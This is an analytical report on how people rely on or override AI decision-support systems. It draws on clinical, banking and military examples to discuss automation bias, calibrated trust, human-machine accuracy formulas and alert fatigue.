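# Lessons for military human-machine teaming from civilian uses of AI

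## What does it mean to rely well on a decision-support system?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an assessment, a warning or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, banks, airlines and software firms have used such systems for years and learned a good deal about how people misuse them. Armed forces now use similar systems to find targets, assess intelligence and plan operations. How much of the civilian experience applies to military use is an open question, and answering it requires a description of failure that fits both settings.

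In a clinic, a decision-support system may read an image. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 video clips. Each doctor made a diagnosis, saw the software's, and then settled on a final one. In a bank, the software often recommends whether to grant a loan, and a member of staff accepts or overrides the recommendation. In a command post, the software may identify possible targets for commanders, as the US military's Maven Smart System does using computer vision and merged data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran.

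Each of these arrangements can have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. The reason for this is that the person is expected to catch the machine's mistakes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, so they accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones.

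Human-machine teaming is a wider idea. It means dividing a task between people and machines so that each acts on what the other does. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, adopted the word "team" in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* over the objection of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. He argues that "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver, and prefers terms such as "supertool" that make clear that the machine serves the person. The committee answered that soldiers have long worked alongside animals, and that belonging to a team does not imply equal authority. It wanted humans in charge, and doubted that a team would automatically do better than a person or a machine alone. It judged that a team will do better only if people can predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions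 from its output and take control in time.

### Four outcomes

Accurate decisions are the easiest of these to count. When there are only two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, each piece of advice leads to one of four results.

| The machine's advice | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right decision | Harmful override |
| Wrong | Commission error | Correction |

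A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both belong in the same cell of the table if the machine's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a flight-simulator study of both errors in 25 pilots. When an automated alert warned of an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal, all the pilots shut the engine down. When the automation failed without raising an alert, for instance by loading a wrong altitude clearance, the pilots missed the failure 55 percent of the time. The study was small and used one simulator, but the pilots were trained and had contrary evidence on the panel in front of them.

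Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A single commission error does not prove it, because someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will eventually follow it when it is wrong, and may still be relying on it sensibly. Algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment, is just as hard to identify from a single decision. Kahn and colleagues count every rejection of correct advice in their experiment as aversion, but concede that some of these participants may simply have felt sure of their first answer.

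Ideally, people's trust in a decision-support system is calibrated, meaning that they rely on it more or less depending on how accurate it is in the case at hand. Matching the system's average accuracy is not enough. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a system that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows its advice in seven out of ten. If the person follows the seven right recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, every decision is correct, but if all three rejections fall on right advice, only four of the ten decisions are correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following advice too often or too seldom and one from failing to tell good advice from bad.

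Trust and reliance are different, although many studies treat them as the same. Trust is an attitude towards the whole system, while reliance is what a person does with a particular recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues note that someone short of time may follow a system without trusting it, so a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of how users will behave.

### When does a person improve on the machine?

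For a two-option task the outcomes reduce to a short formula. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *R* the share of its right advice that the person follows, and *W* the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. The person ends up right either by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

final accuracy = *aR* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*)

Suppose a person follows 95 percent of right advice and 80 percent of wrong advice, however accurate the machine is. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, slightly worse than the machine alone. If the machine is right 60 percent of the time, final accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65, five percentage points better than the machine alone.

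For the person to improve on the machine's accuracy, corrections must outnumber harmful overrides, so (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*) must exceed *a*(1 − *R*). This means that the ratio of the person's rejection rate for wrong advice to that for right advice must exceed the odds that the machine is right. The person in the example rejects wrong advice four times as readily as right advice (20 percent against 5), which is enough only if the machine is less than 80 percent accurate. At 90 percent accuracy the person would have to reject wrong advice more than nine times as readily, and at 99 percent more than ninety-nine times. A better machine therefore makes the human check harder to justify on accuracy alone. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad, so that *R* equals *W*, will on average do no better than the machine however much of its advice he or she follows, provided the machine is right more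 than half the time.

The formula holds *R* and *W* fixed when the machine changes, but people tend to rely too much on strong systems and too little on weak ones. It also doesn't account for choices with more than two options, where someone may reject one wrong answer and choose another. Finally, it gives every error the same weight, which few doctors would accept and no commander should, because approving a strike on the wrong building is not equivalent to passing over a real target.

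The formula fits real data well enough to be instructive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars whether advertised prices were reasonable. An AI system that was right 75 percent of the time advised them. One group saw only its recommendation, while another also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The counts published by Campagner and colleagues allow the same calculation for doctors. In the table below, "followed" means that the final decision agreed with the machine's, whether or not the doctor had agreed from the start.

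| Setting | Machine accuracy (*a*) | Right advice followed (*R*) | Wrong advice followed (*W*) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, recommendation only | 75% | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Used cars, with assessments and explanations | 75% | 77% | 65% | 67% |
| Knee scans | 80% | 80% | 34% | 77% |
| Bowel lesions | 73% | 95% | 58% | 80% |

The car buyers in the second row did better than those in the first only because they followed the machine's advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Across the experiment, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one, and every group was less accurate than the machine alone. An evaluation that reported only final accuracy would have shown the improvement but not the reason for it.

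The two clinical rows are more surprising. The radiologists reading knee scans resisted wrong advice better than any other group in the table, but they were less accurate than the software (a simulated system) because they also rejected one in five correct recommendations. The endoscopists followed most of the wrong advice they received and were still comfortably more accurate than their system, because they seldom rejected correct advice and the system made enough errors for their corrections to matter. A low rate of commission errors therefore does not guarantee a good result, although discussions of military AI focus mostly on automation bias.

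Campagner and colleagues also set a harder test, that the human and machine together should do better than either alone. They prove that, if doctors never change an answer the machine agrees with, they can pass this test only by being right more often than wrong both when they switch to the machine's answer and when they keep their own against it. Three of their seven clinical datasets passed. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who kept their own answer against it were wrong more often than right.

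Larger collections of experiments give similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. In these, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two (by 0.23). The combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger, roughly as the formula predicts. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI using 420 papers, and reports a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two. However, only a small part of that material tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments.

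These averages may understate how well people and machines can perform together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 2024 collection, found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn how reliable the machine was. It also found tentative evidence that joint results were better in experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Small trials, however, can overstate joint performance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a machine is right seven times in ten, and a person picks at random which seven of ten recommendations to follow, the person will still beat the machine about 18 percent of the time.

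Whether to compare a human-machine team with the unaided person or with the machine alone depends on the available alternatives. Where law or policy requires a human decision, as US policy requires human judgment over the use of force, the machine may not decide alone, so improving on the unaided person is a real gain. Comparing the team with the machine is still useful because it shows how well human approval works as a safeguard.

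### The case for borrowing from civilian experience

*Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021), an article by the software engineer Marianne Bellotti in the national-security magazine *War on the Rocks*, was an early explicit statement that armed forces should learn from civilian AI. It argues against using computers to replace people in combat. Its central claim is that automation can make failures rarer but more serious. When technology firms automated server configuration, mistyped commands and forgotten upgrades became less common, so the systems grew faster and more complex, and the remaining errors could spread through many of them almost at once. The other main example is Amazon, where robots reduced accidents from moving goods but raised the pace of work until some warehouses had injury rates five times the industry average.

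She draws three principles from this. The first is to build expertise rather than eliminate it. Intelligence analysts told her company that senior people owe their judgment to years of dull work at the bottom, which planners most want to automate. The second is to combine the different strengths of people and machines. Software can predict from sensor data when an armoured vehicle's parts will fail, she writes, but a mechanic has to judge whether an unfamiliar part from another manufacturer can be substituted. The third is to set error budgets. Organisations should decide in advance how many errors a mission can absorb in a given period, and keep AI out of tasks that can tolerate fewer errors than the technology makes.

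Bellotti ran engineering teams at Rebellion Defense, a company that sold AI software to defence and intelligence clients, and the essay uses its work as a model. She has an obvious interest in the outcome, though advising against AI for some missions does little to help sell it. Her evidence is a bigger weakness. She argues from well-known incidents and professional experience without measured comparisons, and the Amazon case concerns physical strain, not bad advice. Her division of labour is also dated. She assigns pattern matching to people because it is hard for computers, but Maven now uses computer vision to help identify targets.

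Her arithmetic is sounder. She observes that 90 percent accuracy sounds impressive but means ten mistakes in every hundred cases, which would be disastrous in a missile attack. Adding a human in the loop can make this worse, since the person in the worked example above would turn those ten mistakes into twelve or thirteen.

Researchers now have better evidence on this question. The National Academies committee reviewed decades of work on teams, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied the subject several times. Its study of trust in military AI, by Konaev and colleagues, appeared a month before Bellotti's essay and found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI looked directly at trust between people and machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) then compared accidents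 involving Tesla's driver assistance and Boeing and Airbus aircraft with failures in American air defence. There is still little direct evidence about soldiers. In May 2026, when Kahn and colleagues published their experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, they described behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited.

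## What happens when doctors are given wrong advice by a machine?

Medicine has some of the clearest measurements of how wrong machine advice affects trained professionals. Researchers can show doctors an old scan with a known diagnosis, attach a wrong machine opinion and count how many doctors go along with it. Researchers cannot easily plant errors like this in a live targeting system.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

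| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct across the 40 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column weights the published figures by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time. Only the most experienced group did better, by about one percentage point. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to grade the image correctly, but they still erred more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger. They were also less confident in their own grades,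 according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures to clinical practice, because the radiologists were reacting to a supposed product rather than one in daily use. The experiment also included no readings without a suggestion, so nobody can tell how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

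Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan included the missing comparison in a randomised experiment, also published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case histories and chest X-rays of patients in acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases without AI and six with it, and in three of those six the researchers had deliberately biased the model. According to the University of Michigan, one biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

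Without help from a model, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians were also shown an explanation, an X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model. With explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case in which the highlighting fell on bone density, outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

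### Newer systems and language models

Later experiments give a more mixed picture of whether experience protects doctors from wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With 30 readings in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially since the most experienced mammogram readers clearly were not.

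In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's prediction in view and also diagnosed the cases without it. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the assisted diagnoses, and in 93 of these the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. The wrong prediction therefore reversed a correct diagnosis only 12 times, which suggests less automation bias than the 93 shared errors would on their own.

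A wrong prediction can only spoil a diagnosis that would otherwise have been right. On the published counts, at most 39 of the model's 120 errors were in such cases, so the 12 reversals should be compared with those 39 rather than all 120. The model therefore misled pathologists in at least three of every ten cases where it could have. The 81 errors that the model and pathologists shared are a separate problem, because human review catches few of a machine's mistakes if people and machines find the same cases hard.

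Unlike earlier systems, language models offer a fluent argument with references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested the effect of those references. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. CORA ran on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and its wrong answers were its own errors rather than ones written by the researchers.

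Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The risk appears only in the cases where the physician began with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one citation seemed to support it.

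These numbers are small, and the researchers recorded the physicians' opinions of the citations but did not vary them experimentally. Physicians who were already unsure of an answer may have been more inclined to see support for the alternative. Still, the citations cannot have truly supported a wrong answer, although a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the point at issue. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation on the right topic may be more dangerous than no citation, because it gives the impression that someone has checked. Training in AI may not prevent this, since they also cite a study in which flawed language-model suggestions lowered the accuracy of doctors who had received such training.

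Llama-4 Scout is well behind the best current models. A stronger model would have made fewer mistakes, but physicians would not necessarily have caught a larger share of the ones it did make.

### Why clinicians go along with a wrong answer

One explanation is that people search less for themselves once a machine has searched for them. The best support comes from older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work in which incorrect prompts caused readers to miss cancers that they had found unaided. These omission errors are hard to explain unless readers thought unmarked areas needed less attention. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

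Doctors' own accounts of their behaviour only partly fit this. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for each change they made after seeing an AI result. When they changed a grade, they said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. So they sometimes looked at the image again after seeing the AI result, and sometimes felt reassured without a second look. Direct observation would help settle how often each happens, and Dratsch's team told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that it planned to track radiologists' eye movements.

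Anchoring is a different process, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment towards it. Dratsch's radiologists could see a suggestion while they graded. Chanda's physicians had to give their own answer first, and they kept about 65 percent of their right answers when CORA contradicted them, a better result than any group of radiologists achieved. The tasks differ too much to prove that the order caused this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more direct test, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional reference materials.

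Asking the doctor to answer first also creates a risk if the machine can see the answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tests 21 language models with and without a clinician's comments on the case. Compared with having no comments, every model placed the right diagnosis among its top three more often when the comments were sound and less often when they were deliberately misleading. If a doctor tells the system what he or she suspects, its agreement is therefore not an independent second opinion.

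Doctors probably also defer more to a system that has been right before, which is why Dratsch's team began with ten correct suggestions. The evidence for this is thinner than for the other two explanations, because neither Dratsch's nor Jabbour's team compared systems with and without a good record. A good record cannot be the whole explanation, because the clinicians in the Michigan experiment were misled even though they saw as many biased predictions as ordinary ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice did similar damage under either label, so some of this deference may be to advice in general rather than to machines.

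Some evidence from working clinics, however, suggests that doctors do not simply copy a machine's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of specialists who received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which counts against wholesale copying. But the analysis did not isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it does not show how specialists respond to bad advice. Trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* mostly insisted that they make the decision themselves, and one would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Three admitted to a case in which an output had nearly swayed them. Given the results of the experiments, the trainees' confidence is not good evidence of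 how they would act.

### Does the pair beat either alone?

A doctor who is sometimes misled may still gain from the machine overall. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone only in decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options. The gap was 0.27 standard deviations. Diagnosis and target identification are both decision tasks. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better, but that figure rests on 34 results and is not distinguishable from zero.

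Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule a machine at it, which would explain why it matters so much whether the person or the AI is better at the task. They point to a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy of 73 percent on different tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. If the explanation is right, human review is most reliable on tasks that the reviewer already does well without the machine.

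Showing explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average. In nearly all the experiments, the machine gave a complete answer for a person to accept or reject. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the machine each did the parts they were better at.

The search for these experiments ended in June 2023, before most research on language models, but later medical results look similar. *AI Consilium* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI beat doctors without it but did not automatically beat the AI alone. Two reviews from 2026 find that language models help clinicians on average, but that the effects vary by model and type of case and that there is a substantial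 risk of publication bias.

Counts from the two large 2026 experiments show that physicians lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice. Physicians using CORA answered 82.6 percent of questions correctly, while CORA alone would have scored about 87.5 percent on the same questions. A physician who always knew whether their own answer or CORA's was right would have scored 94 percent. When only one of the two was right, physicians wrongly rejected CORA's answer 61 times and rightly rejected it 31 times.

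Errors were more lopsided in the lung pathology study. The pathologists made 366 errors when the model's prediction was right and 94 when it was wrong. The model's predictions were right in almost 98 percent of cases, while the pathologists' final diagnoses were right in 91 percent. If every error matters equally, hospitals that worried only about automation bias would be addressing the smaller problem.

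### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a trial that organised the work differently. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women randomly assigned to this double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

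The software, a commercial product called Transpara, estimated how likely each examination was to show cancer. Examinations with a higher risk went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. In interim results reported by ecancer, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. They are the closest available measure of omission errors in screening, although some are tumours too new for anyone to have seen. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The 12 percent difference could be due to chance. The trial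 was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did so with far less work for the radiologists.

This trial is better evidence than any of the experiments above because it counts real cancers in a real screening programme. By contrast, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that the older marking software made screening less accurate across a whole population (0.871 against 0.919 on a measure where 1 is perfect). Better software must account for some of the change. The workflow probably does too, since it used the machine's estimate mainly to decide when a second reader was worthwhile. The trial cannot separate the two effects, and because no group relied on the software alone, it cannot show that doctors and software together did better than the software would have done by itself.

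The trial also included no deliberately wrong advice, so it does not contradict the mammography experiment. Radiologists may well have followed some of the software's mistakes and still performed better overall with its help. The difference between the two designs matters in practice for armed forces, because a headquarters could use software to decide which images deserve a second analyst, which would be close to the Swedish arrangement, or to propose targets for an officer to approve, which would be closer to Dratsch's.

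### When the machine is far ahead

Most of the systems described so far were only moderately better than their users, if at all. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is an exception. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file provides only the information requested. If someone orders a test that is not in the file, the model generates a result consistent with the rest of the case. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests.

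MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others' work for consistency. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes results published in *Science* in October 2026. The system was right in 83 percent of the hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

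The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. The technology site TechCrunch objected that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, not to lone generalists, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. A study in a Boston hospital is to follow. But the emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and the gap there is still 33 percentage points.

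The published scores compare physicians with the system and do not cover physicians overruling it, but they allow a rough estimate of the effect. The system gets 83 of every 100 hard cases right, and the estimate assumes that a doctor is as likely to be right on the 17 it gets wrong as on the other 83. A doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would then correct about 6 of the system's 17 errors but replace about 53 of its 83 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. A doctor with perfect judgment about when to overrule would raise the score from 83 to about 89. In the emergency cases, always insisting would correct about 9 diagnoses and make about 42 wrong.

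The assumption is too favorable to the doctor, because people and machines tend to fail on the same cases, as the pathologists and their model did. But the estimate counts only overrides in which the doctor replaces the machine's diagnosis with another. A doctor who notices that an answer does not fit the patient can order another test or call a specialist without knowing the right answer. That is a more realistic use of human review when the machine is much better at diagnosis, and it does less harm when the doctor's doubt is mistaken.

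The simulation also removes one of the best reasons for a doctor to overrule a machine, which is having information the machine lacks. Both could request the same facts and received them in writing. A study of 76 real emergency patients, also published in *Science* in 2026, suggests that the amount of information matters. OpenAI's o1-preview model reached the exact or a very close diagnosis about 67 percent of the time when patients first arrived, against roughly 55 and 50 percent for two physicians, but Hoodline (2026) reports that the gap shrank as more of the patient's chart became available. The model worked from text alone, while Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that a clinician at the bedside can also use images, sounds and the patient's manner. An override based on one of these is more likely to be right than one based on a second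 reading of the same file.

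## Why do people ignore warnings that are right?

In most of the experiments above, a doctor weighed a machine's opinion when deciding a case. Many decision-support systems instead screen every patient, prescription or payment and interrupt someone only when a case looks suspicious. People who use these systems often make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct warnings. One reason is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because most earlier ones were false or trivial.

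### Why most alarms are false

Alert fatigue begins with the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real. It catches 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. That produces 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 8 percent of alarms are real. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases that the system catches and *f* the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, then

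share of alarms that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Half of this system's alarms would be true if 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were real, but fewer than one in a hundred would be true if only 10 were. At the original base rate of 1 percent, the false-alarm rate *f* would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent for half the alarms to be true.

The people who answer the alarms see 11 false alarms for every true one, rather than *s* or *f*. Checking each alarm takes time and usually turns up nothing, so they check less carefully and eventually dismiss alarms without reading them. They dismiss the true ones too, because true and false alarms look the same on the screen. When the system raises no alarm, it is almost always right, because only 10 of the 8,920 cases it leaves unflagged are real. The same person can therefore have good reason to trust the system when it raises no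 alarm and to doubt it when it does. Air defence crews face a similar problem, since hostile aircraft are usually rare among those they track.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors can find sepsis hard to recognise in time. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software keeps patient records for many American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

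*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. The model had a 63 percent chance of scoring a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.63), compared with 50 percent for random guessing. It flagged 18 percent of all stays and still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases.

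On these counts, 12 percent of the flagged stays (843 of 6,971) involved sepsis. The low base rate explains only part of this, since about 40 percent of alarms from the system in the worked example would have been correct at the same base rate. Most of the true alarms were also redundant. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

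Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, so a prediction could count as correct even if a doctor had already recognised the sepsis. A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics has good reason to dismiss such a warning, even though it is correct.

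*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported in 2026 that a meta-analysis put the average at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

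It had released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The table gives results at the threshold where the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

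| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Other patients wrongly flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alarms were real in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been real. A hospital therefore cannot use the AUC alone to judge how many false alarms to expect.

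The new version did better than the old one on every measure at all four sites, but it still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The test excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases because those patients became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

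### Drug warnings and money-laundering alerts

Hospital software also warns doctors when a prescription may cause an allergic reaction or interact badly with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of the alerts, depending on the study, and expert reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate was at least 63 percent for allergy alerts but ranged from 0 to 95 percent for drug interactions. These ranges are wide partly because the studies covered different hospitals and used different criteria, so an average would mean little.

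A high override rate is weak evidence of alert fatigue, since overriding a useless alert is the right decision. But inappropriate overrides do appear to harm patients. All five of the studies that examined adverse drug effects from them reported an increase.

Banks have a similar problem with software that flags transactions for possible money laundering, but official figures on false alarms are scarce. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, acknowledges in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) that it lacks detailed data on the stage where staff separate real alerts from false ones. For the next stage, it relies on a survey of 13 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, which found that 42 percent of the alerts that staff had not dismissed as false led to a report.

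The best independent estimate comes from *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which drew on published data and 63 interviews. It found that roughly 70 to 95 percent of alerts were false. Only 2 to 10 percent of alerts led to a report, and less than 10 percent of reports were of immediate use to law enforcement. On these figures, 1,000 alerts produce 20 to 100 reports, of which police can immediately use fewer than ten.

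Bank staff cannot dismiss these alerts without reviewing them. FinCEN estimates that staff take 20 minutes to evaluate a case and another 25 to document a decision not to report it. Redhead adds that regulators have punished banks that cut costs by monitoring less, which encourages other banks to keep their monitoring broad. Managers who would be blamed for a missed case have good reason to accept many false alarms, especially when other people have to check them.

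### Judgment, habit and aversion

People may dismiss a correct warning because they reasonably judge that it adds nothing, because they dismiss warnings out of habit, or because of algorithm aversion. The reason matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about the others.

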